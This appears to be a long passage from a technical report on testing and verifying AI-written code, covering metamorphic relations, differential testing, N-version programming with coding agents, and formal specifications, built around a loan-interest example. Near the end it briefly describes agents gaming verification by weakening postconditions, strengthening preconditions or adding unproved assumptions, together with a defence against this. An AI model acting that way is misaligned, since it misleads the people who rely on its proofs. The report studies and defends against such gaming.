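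These results are encouraging for detecting slips, but they provide little evidence about detecting misunderstandings. The planted faults were small automatic changes, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. Liu and colleagues chose programs whose subject the students already knew, checked the specifications carefully, and removed invalid relations before the experiment. If whoever writes the relations misunderstands the domain, even several quite different relations can be useless. For example, the agent's loan function passes the tests for doubling the principal, adding up periods and moving the dates by a month.

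*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) addresses part of this problem by judging relations on whether they catch planted errors of meaning, which the usual small changes to code don't represent well. So far the metric covers only very small programs that return a single number.

### Relations that turn out to be false

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that once somebody has written a relation, a computer can apply it to millions of generated inputs. A false relation can therefore produce a very large number of false alarms. In a study of language models that the paper describes, researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. True relations are hard to write for language tasks because changing a word can change the meaning, but false relations also occur in ordinary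 software.

In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write relations for ten widely used software libraries. Two of the researchers reviewed the 3,318 distinct relations and kept the 2,685 that both considered applicable. For YAML, a text format for settings and data, one of these relations was that adding spaces, tabs or blank lines to the end of a document should not change how a program reads it.

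Three hours of testing with this relation produced 141 failures, all with the same cause. YAML documents can contain blocks of text in which spaces and line breaks are part of the content. If a document ends inside such a block without a final line break, the added spaces become part of the text, so the library correctly read the changed document differently. The relation holds for most YAML documents, which probably explains why two experienced reviewers accepted it.

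The researchers then told ChatGPT what had caused the failures and gave it an example of a failing input. ChatGPT restricted the relation to documents that end with a line break. Another three hours of testing produced 162 failures. These followed a different pattern, but the researchers again considered them false alarms. The correction had dealt mainly with cases like the example.

To limit such problems, Qian and colleagues ran each test for five minutes and discarded it if it failed on more than 0.01% of its runs. This rule accounted for 98.7% of the tests they discarded at that stage. The filter makes sense for mature libraries, where a test that fails often is more likely to be wrong than the library is, but a misunderstanding in an agent's new code can affect a large share of inputs. The correct relation about moving the loan's dates fails on 41% of the moves within 2025, so this filter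 would have discarded it.

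## Comparing the program with another version (differential testing)

In differential testing, the tester runs two programs on the same inputs and tries to explain every disagreement. This can expose errors that a program applies consistently, which metamorphic relations miss. For example, if a program divides by 360 instead of 365 on every loan, a second program that divides by 365 would expose the error on a one-day loan, for which the two programs return 3.33 and 3.29. The second program can have errors of its own, as long as they differ from those in the first.

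*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the method after several years of its use on C compilers at the computer company Digital. The test system generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and compared the results. When the results differed, the system shortened the program step by step, keeping each cut that preserved the difference. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, and a person then worked out the cause.

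When two programs disagree, either may be wrong. At Digital, most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers. Both results may also be acceptable, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. Or the input may be invalid, in which case neither result means much. McKeeman's system caught many invalid inputs by running the generated program again with extra checks and discarding it if it broke the rules of C.

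A financial library that supports several day-count conventions is convenient to compare with the loan function. The table shows the results when the tester sets the library to the loan agreement's rule, which divides calendar days by 365.

| Loan of 10,000 | Agent's function | Library | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan 2025 to 1 Jan 2026 | 1,200.00 | 1,200.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 Jan to 1 Mar 2025 | 200.00 | 193.97 | 6.03 |
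| 1 Apr to 13 Jun 2025 | 240.00 | 240.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 Jan to 2 Jan 2025 | 3.33 | 3.29 | 0.04 |

The function and the library agree on the whole year, as expected, and on the third loan by coincidence. The function counts 72 days out of 360 and the library counts 73 out of 365, and both equal a fifth of a year. For loans shorter than a year, the two can agree only at 73, 146, 219 or 292 days, so a test with one loan of random length would miss the error at most about 1% of the time. The strict-increase test needed about 240 cases to reduce the risk of missing it to that level.

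### What to compare besides the answer

Two programs can return the same value and still behave differently. McKeeman's system also recorded whether a compiler crashed, ran forever or stopped abnormally. For business software, the tester should also compare the records each program writes, the messages it sends and the errors it raises. A loan function might return the right interest but post it to the wrong month's accounts. It might also accept an end date before the start date when the other program rejects it.

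McKeeman lists command-line options, configuration files and environment variables as inputs that testers forget. When his team first generated compiler options at random, one compiler failed to compile its own header files.

Comparing intermediate results also helps, because a wrong one may not affect the final answer. On a loan of 1, both rules give 0.02 for January and February after rounding, but one program counts 60 days and the other 59. Tolerances can also hide errors. If the tester ignored differences under ten cents, the one-day loan in the table would pass.

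### A trusted library or an expert's program

The library helps only if someone chooses the right convention. An agent that mistakenly used 30E/360 in its function would choose the same setting in the library, and the two programs would give the same results for every loan. But a person can check one setting against the loan agreement more easily than a whole function. The tester can also run the library under every convention it supports to find the one that matches the agent's function. Here 30E/360 would match on every loan, so the tester would know to check whether the loan agreement specifies it.

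In specialised scientific work there may be no such library, so an expert has to write the second program. *LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates the properties of particles such as protons from the theory of the strong nuclear force. Its agent used the model GPT-5.4 to write programs for 70 calculations, and all of them ran. The results matched those of the expert's program to the limits of the computer's precision in 63 cases, differed only by an overall sign in 3, and were wrong in 4.

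The four wrong programs had passed automatic code checks and a test run, but the test run showed only that a program ran without errors. Comparing the numbers with the expert's was the first real check of the physics. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 56 programs matched, 3 differed by a sign and 11 failed. Some of these failed only because they arranged their output differently. In the group with the most failures, the main cause was that the model had assigned the wrong quark types to the particles.

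Gao and colleagues count the sign differences as mismatched conventions rather than failures. That seems fair for judging the agent, but a mismatched sign can still cause errors if the output is read by a program that uses the opposite convention.

The main drawback is the time it takes. By their estimate, an expert needs one to eight hours to write a program for one of these calculations, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The comparison makes most sense for the first of many similar calculations, or for an especially important result. When Gao and colleagues used the agent to compute a quantity nobody had computed before, they checked it against an independently written program, and the two agreed within the statistical uncertainty.

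### The old system

If an agent is replacing or changing existing software, testers can compare the new version with the old one. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes this practice at Google, where engineers run two versions of a system on the same input. A tester can find unintended changes this way with little knowledge of the domain.

However, the old system may be wrong. Suppose the lender's old software had always used 30E/360, contrary to its agreements. A correct replacement would produce different results on almost every loan, and a tester who trusted the old system would change the replacement to match. McKeeman notes that comparing old and new compilers flags every changed result, "correct or not". The lender could discover from these differences that it has been charging the wrong amount for years, provided someone checks the agreements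 before deciding which program to fix.

Some disagreements between the versions are also intended. If the request is to correct the handling of leap years, some results for 2024 should change, while results for loans within 2025 should stay the same. Writing down the expected differences before running the comparison makes it harder to explain away an unexpected one.

### The developer's patch

In benchmarks built from real projects, an AI-written patch can also be compared with the patch that human developers wrote for the same issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used this comparison to examine 877 patches by three agents. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the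 patches (7.8%) failed.

They then used a tool called PatchDiff to look for further differences. It finds functions that lead to the changed code, gives an AI model both patches, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. To exclude tests with unstable results, it runs each one 20 times on both versions. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%).

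In one case, the mathematics library SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating the point (1, 2) with automatic simplification off. The agent's patch disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, while the developers' patch fixed the check. Both patches removed the reported error. PatchDiff's test then tried to create a point that did have an imaginary coordinate, and the agent's version allowed it.

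Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand.

| Verdict | Patches | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | The patch broke something that had worked (11) or fixed only part of the issue (6) |
| Correct | 4 | The developers' patch included an unrelated change (2), or the test used an invalid input (2) |
| Uncertain | 51 | The issue did not say which behaviour was right |

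Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed all the developers' tests, so the comparison found errors that those tests missed. In 8 of the 22, the error came from an extra change that the agent made and the developers did not, which suggests that reviewers should look closely at changes nobody requested.

Many cases stayed uncertain because a patch has to settle details that the issue never mentions. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib raised an error when a user tried to save a figure in a form that Python could load again. The agent's patch dropped the figure's link to its canvas, the surface it is drawn on, and left the link empty after loading. With the developers' patch, the canvas was still available. The issue was only about removing the error. Users may depend on having the canvas, or nobody may care, and we can't tell from the developers' code which of its details were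 deliberate.

This is the requirement gap again, and more testing cannot close it. Between 29% and 95% of the inspected patches were incorrect, depending on how the 51 uncertain patches are counted. The researchers estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were incorrect, a figure that includes none of the uncertain ones. The agents are old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones, but vague issues would cause the same difficulty today.

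A reference patch is also only one acceptable solution. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' code, some by changing a different part of the program. They conclude that a difference in behaviour proves a patch wrong only if the input is valid and the requirement determines the answer. Otherwise, the difference raises a good question to ask someone. A more basic problem is that new work has no developer's patch yet.

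### A second program with the same misunderstanding

When none of these comparators is available, a tester can ask an agent to write a second version. This used to double the cost of a project, but is now cheap. However, the second version may also use 30E/360, in which case the comparison will show no difference. Sampling several programs to find unclear requests has the same problem.

Engineers faced this problem before coding agents existed, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide from radar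 data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, comparing 241 results per input with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

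Some of the shared errors were misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared errors, since an earlier experiment had helped to debug it. They suggested that compilers and tests may catch most individual slips but miss the misconceptions that people share. If so, by the time two programs pass their tests, many of the errors that would have made their outputs differ are already gone.

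Comparing two programs can expose a misconception even when both share it. One program with the straight-line error failed on 231 inputs because of it, while another, which built the same false idea into a different calculation, failed on only 37 of those. Comparing the two would have exposed the error on the other 194. Two programs that fail on the same input may also give different wrong answers, so the number of shared failures is an upper limit on the number a comparison would miss.

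Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that some critics had misdescribed the experiment.

### Why independence fails even when nobody communicates

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this result. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

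P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the programs' failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be just the first term, (E[θ])². The second term, the variance of θ, measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. So programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when they are written separately.

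Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest.

- Average failure rate of one program: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
- Both fail, if failures were independent: 0.005² = 0.000025
- Both fail, in fact: 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

The true chance that both programs fail is 100 times the predicted one. When one program fails, the chance that the other also fails is 0.0025/0.005, or 50%, compared with 0.5% if their failures were independent. A tester who expected a second version to reveal nearly every error could miss half of them.

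A misunderstanding of the domain can make θ high on most inputs. If 80% of the programs agents write from the vague loan request use 30E/360, and the rest count calendar days over 365, then θ is 0.8 for almost every loan that does not run for a whole year. If the first program is wrong, a second will agree with it four times out of five.

That 80% figure is invented, and in practice nobody knows θ for a new task. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual for this reason. The model explains why agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than it seems, but a tester cannot use it to work out how much weaker.

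### How often AI-written programs fail together

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million random inputs. The other 21 again failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with two or more failing on 429 inputs rather than the expected 115.

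Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle containing them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

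The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents. In 158 pairs of programs by different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing the programs in any of those 87 pairs would probably have revealed nothing. The mistake is close to the kind that matters most for this report, because the code was a reasonable implementation of the wrong geometric idea and had passed 200 tests.

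*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency on many smaller problems. The study had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, it compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they would be expected to share one failure by chance. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on edge cases.

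Part of this excess arises because some tests are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. It is still a problem for the tester, because a comparison misses any error that both programs share, whatever the cause. The models were mostly small or old, and stronger ones tended to fail in more distinctive ways. But contest problems state exactly what the program must do. Requests that leave out a rule, as the loan request does, give models another reason to make the same mistake, and neither experiment measured how often that happens.

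### Making the second version more independent

Asking the same model again with a different prompt does little to make its programs fail independently. Nogueira and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and for unconventional solutions, but programs written with different prompts failed together almost as often as programs written with the same prompt. Changing the programming language helped slightly, and changing the model helped more, although failures remained far from independent.

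Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates under methods A and B, the chance that both versions fail is:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative, when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. So the tester should look for a method that fails on different inputs, even if it is no more reliable overall.

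For catching domain misunderstandings, giving the second agent a different source to read seems more promising than changing the language or prompt. If one agent works from the request and another from the loan agreement, a rule missing from the request no longer affects both programs. None of these experiments tested this, since every program in them came from a common description of the task. This approach would also fail if the agreement were unclear or both agents misread it.

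Keeping the authors apart also has a drawback. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against writing several versions of the software for its 777 aircraft because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against errors in the requirements. In the loan example, one agent that asks the lender how to count days is more useful than two that guess separately.

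### Reading agreement and disagreement

When two programs disagree on a task with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, so their average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. Valentin and colleagues, cited by Ron and colleagues, propose using disagreement between sampled programs as a sign of error when there is no oracle.

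The disagreement rate gives only a minimum for the error rate. In the invented example where 80% of loan functions use 30E/360, two randomly chosen functions disagree about a part-year loan 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The tester could infer an error rate of at least half that, 16%, but the true rate is 80%.

Majority voting works well against errors made by individual programs. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Within each of the three languages, exactly 419 inputs caused two or more programs to fail together, so the failures that remained after voting most likely came from the shared mistake about circles.

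If most programs have the same misunderstanding, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single program. If 80% of loan functions wrongly use 30E/360, a vote among three gives the wrong interest 89.6% of the time. A tester who sees two results of 200.00 and one of 193.97 should therefore ask the lender which day-count rule the loan uses before discarding the odd result, because it may be the correct one.

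## Specifications and proofs, and whether the specification is right

Two programs that share a misunderstanding will agree on every input the tester tries. Instead of a second program, someone can write a specification, which states the required behaviour exactly enough for a machine to check the program against it. The properties in earlier sections were partial specifications, because many different programs satisfy each of them. A complete specification of the loan function determines the interest for every principal and pair of dates. It rules out the 30E/360 function if it follows the loan agreement, but whoever writes it can make the same mistake that the function contains.

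### Contracts checked while the program runs

A contract for a piece of code consists of preconditions, which must hold before the code runs, as in property-based tests; postconditions, which must hold when it finishes; and invariants, which must hold before and after every operation. For the loan function, the postcondition is the formula for the interest. An invariant for the lender's records might be that no balance is negative.

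A program can check its contracts each time it runs and stop when one fails. These checks cover real inputs that no tester thought of, but a passing result applies only to that run. They also catch only what the contract forbids, and Moonwell's check that a price was above zero forbade too little. AI models often write checks that are just as weak. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of every list.

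### Tests derived from a state model

Some rules concern the order of events and are awkward to express in a contract on one function. Suppose the lender's software also records payments. A tester can write a small model that tracks whether a loan is active or repaid, its balance, and the date up to which the borrower has paid interest. The model also defines how each action, such as a payment, changes these. In model-based testing, a tool generates sequences of actions from the model, performs them on the real software, and compares the software with the model after each step. If the borrower pays back 5,000 of the principal on 1 March and the rest on 1 April, the interest for March should be 50.96, but software that still used the original principal would charge 101.92.

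When the two agree, the software follows the model on the sequences the tool tried. The model can still be wrong, and AI-written models often misdescribe the system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports a case from the SysMoBench benchmark in which Claude was asked for a formal model of etcd, a data store that uses the Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI models, the benchmark's scores were close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for conformance to the actual code.

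A model copied from the loan function would also count days by 30E/360, so even perfect conformance between the two wouldn't help a tester find misunderstandings. Like a property or a metamorphic relation, the model needs to come from a source outside the code.

### Proof, and two specifications of the same loan

A machine-checked proof covers every input the precondition allows. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts, a verifier turns the code and its contracts into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean and Rocq, a person or an AI agent writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

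Two postconditions for the loan function show what a proof can and can't settle. Let C(d) be the number of calendar days from some fixed date to the date d. Let N(d) be 360 × year + 30 × month + day, with day 31 counted as day 30. The interest must equal:

- Specification A: principal × 0.12 × (C(end) − C(start)) / 365
- Specification B: principal × 0.12 × (N(end) − N(start)) / 360

The agent's function calculates exactly the formula in B, so it is easy to prove that it satisfies B for every principal and every pair of dates. A function that follows the agreement satisfies A but fails against B. The agent's function fails against A, and the loan from 1 January to 1 March 2025 is a counterexample. A proof closes only the evaluation gap, which is the limit that Krentsel and colleagues describe.

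| Check | What passing shows | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contract checked at run time | This run obeyed the contract | The contract |
| Tests from a state model | The software matched the model on the sequences tried | The model |
| Proof about a separate model of the code | The model always meets the specification | The specification, the proof checker, and that the model matches the code |
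| Proof about the source code | The code always meets the specification under the stated assumptions | The specification, the assumptions, the verifier and the compiler |
| Proof about the compiled program | The same, for the code the machine runs | The specification, the proof checker, and a model of the processor and operating system |

Readers must still trust the specification, however strong the method used to check the software is. The Ethereum Foundation lists "the theorem statements themselves" among the things readers must trust when relying on a set of Lean proofs about a system called SP1.

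### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work reportedly took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026; Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

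The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on generated inputs to find crashes. Its test programs pass each input to one entry point of a library. Claude proved that 239 of these entry points exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. In some cases it had to patch bugs first. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and assume a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of how Linux behaves. Bugs may remain in other entry points of the same libraries and in programs that use several threads.

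The specifications came from existing tests, so nobody had to reconsider what the libraries should compute. A proof of this kind would succeed for the 30E/360 function, because the function never crashes. But a test can also assert a rule about the domain, and a proof then checks that rule for all inputs instead of a sample. Running the strict-increase test on random cases can miss the loan error, but an attempt to prove the same property would fail.

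OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes two further results in the project that went beyond crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The team then ran both interpreters on more than 1.7 million generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, perhaps 850 programs, were known edge cases. Because the new interpreter had already been proved to follow the formal description, this comparison mainly tested whether the description matches CPython.

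Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) makes this point about similar work on the processors in most PCs. In November 2026 Google researchers applied the approach to richer properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol has several security properties, such as keeping past messages secret if someone later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance.

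### Bugs in software with proofs

Software with a valid proof can still fail, usually because the proof relies on a false assumption about something outside it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code, and three were in the specifications.

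Programs with AI-written proofs can also have bugs in code the proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could exhaust the computer's memory by declaring an enormous size. That bug was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

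Even the display of a proof can be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear with check marks. The bug was not in the kernel's logic, and a patch exists.

Better engineering can remove bugs like these from the software around a proof. A false assumption about the domain is harder to find because the software may run without errors. A proof about Moonwell's lending code could have been valid at every step and still not stopped the bots from taking the cbETH, if it relied on the false assumption that every price feed reports dollars.

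### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

AI agents have become good at proving that a program meets a specification they are given. In *AutoSpec* (2026), the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, completed the proof in 73.0% of 159 tasks where it was given both the program and its specification. Results are more mixed when the agent also has to write the specification.

People get specifications wrong too, even for short exercises. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 exercises with human-written specifications in Lean, and judged 80 of the specifications flawed. The benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. In 48 cases, the writer made a mistake in the formal language. A common mistake was writing "P and Q" where the exercise meant "if P, then Q". In the loan example, that would turn "if the end date is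 not before the start date, the interest follows the formula" into a requirement that the end date never be before the start date, which no function can guarantee. In another 21 cases, the writer misread the exercise.

Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the flawed specifications. For many of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the flawed specification. Comparing each specification with an independently written one exposed most of the errors.

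The agents' own specifications were much better. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a defensible specification for 98.8% of the exercises. The agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. For 13 exercises, the description supported two reasonable readings, the benchmark's and another. These are small examples of the requirement gap, which a more capable agent wouldn't close.

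A high rate of successful proofs can also be weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as whether the program ends and had proved nothing about its answers. The model had not been asked for postconditions, so the fault was in treating Dafny's acceptance as a measure of correctness.

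The researchers' system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs in one Rust benchmark and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. The specifications were most likely wrong or too weak, although a faulty test or tool could cause the same result.

An agent that sees a wrong program while writing its specification may copy the error into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models programming-contest problem descriptions and people's C solutions, without saying whether the solutions were right. The models wrote contracts for the programs, and the tool Frama-C tried to prove that each program satisfied its contract. The table shows the results for the 903 wrong programs.

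| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, and the program fails it | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Specification copies the program's error, and the program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Specification too weak, and the program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Specification wrong, but the program fails it anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Unclear | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Specification has invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

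Only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a clearly faithful specification. When a wrong program passed, it was more often because the specification copied the program's error than because the specification was too weak. A specification that copies an error can still have a detailed and exact postcondition, like specification B for the loan, so searching for missing or empty postconditions won't find it.

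A failed proof is weak evidence that a program is wrong here, because most correct programs failed too. A successful proof is better evidence that the program is correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C verified 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones. If half of all programs were wrong, about one in eight verified programs would be wrong. These rates could be quite different for other work. The models ran with reasoning turned off, and the researchers classified specifications by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgment. Contest descriptions also state the whole task, unlike the loan request.

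### Checking a specification

Since a proof can't reveal a wrong specification, someone has to check the specification separately:

1. Write it from the request and the domain documents, without looking at the code.
2. Try it on settled examples, with both right and wrong outputs.
3. Confirm that it accepts a program known to be right and rejects programs known to be wrong.
4. Look for a trivial program that satisfies it, and make sure that it can be satisfied at all.
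5. Derive consequences from it and ask an expert whether they are true.
6. Don't let the agent that writes the proof change it.

The table applies some of these checks to specifications A and B, and to a weak one that requires only that interest is never negative.

| Check | A: calendar days over 365 | B: 30E/360 | Interest is never negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 193.97 for 1 January to 1 March 2025 | yes | no | yes |
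| Rejects 200.00 for the same loan | yes | no | no |
| Rejects 12% compounded yearly | yes | yes | no |
| Rejects a function that always returns 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Extra interest if the loan ends on 31 January, not 30 January | 3.29 | 0.00 | any amount |

Specification B rejects the trivial function and one of the wrong programs, so those checks alone would wrongly suggest that it is correct. A confirmed value for a date on which the two rules differ, or an expert's answer about 31 January, exposes the error.

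Correct programs can be harder to verify when the specification is written without the code. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one correct program used a short formula to count the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern, while the problem defined the pattern step by step. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. When it also had the description, it wrote a step-by-step specification that was closer to the problem, but the automatic solvers couldn't finish the proof. Across all three models, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the correct programs when the model was given only the code, and 9.3% when it was given only the description.

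Much of this effort goes into the intermediate facts that a proof needs, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. These facts depend on how the code works, so it seems sensible to write the precondition and postcondition first, lock them, and then show the agent the code so that it can supply the intermediate facts.

Examples with settled answers should include wrong outputs as well as right ones when they are used to check a specification. Vempaty and colleagues describe Post2Exe, a technique that turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on both kinds of output. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the specification accepts the right answer, 7, but it also accepts 0, and only a test with a wrong output would reveal that.

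The next section covers how to choose the wrong programs for the third check. Including a program known to be right is also important, because it can reveal a specification that is too strict. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model wrote a specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition was too weak because it allowed any capital letter in place of a lower-case one. The precondition was also too strong, because it excluded valid characters such as "+". The verifier accepted both this specification and an empty one.

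A precondition that is too strong can completely hide a domain misunderstanding. If someone adds a precondition to specification A that the loan runs from 1 January 2025 to 1 January 2026, the agent's 30E/360 function provably satisfies the specification. The tester should therefore list the real inputs that the precondition excludes.

In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, and then every program passes. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right value is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. There are also specifications that no program can satisfy. The agents in *WybeCoder* (2026) were allowed to prove that a task was impossible, and most of the models did so for 12 specifications in one benchmark.

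An expert can judge the consequences of a specification without reading formal notation. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain whose main property was that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees when it runs. Someone who knows the system can tell whether this is the right guarantee. Similarly, the lender can answer the earlier question about whether a loan costs less in February than in January, and a proof tool can derive the answer that B implies.

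The last step guards against an agent that makes its own task easier, for example by weakening a postcondition, strengthening a precondition, or adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an automatic defence that extracts the specification from the finished program, compares it with the original, and searches for unproved assumptions. This protects the specification from changes but doesn't show whether the original was right.

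### Whether proof can replace review

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and argues that proofs suit language models well because the proof checker rejects invented steps and the agent tries again. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* similarly argues that if AI can do the hardest part of verification, software owners could prove the absence of security weaknesses instead of racing to patch them.

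*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about proofs but objects to calling software "formally verified". People can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, but to check a claim of verification they have to read the definitions and the model of the environment, and a mistake in any of these can make the proof worthless. Keles wants people to name the properties they verified and everything they took on trust. For some software, such as user interfaces, Keles doubts that a general definition of correctness exists.

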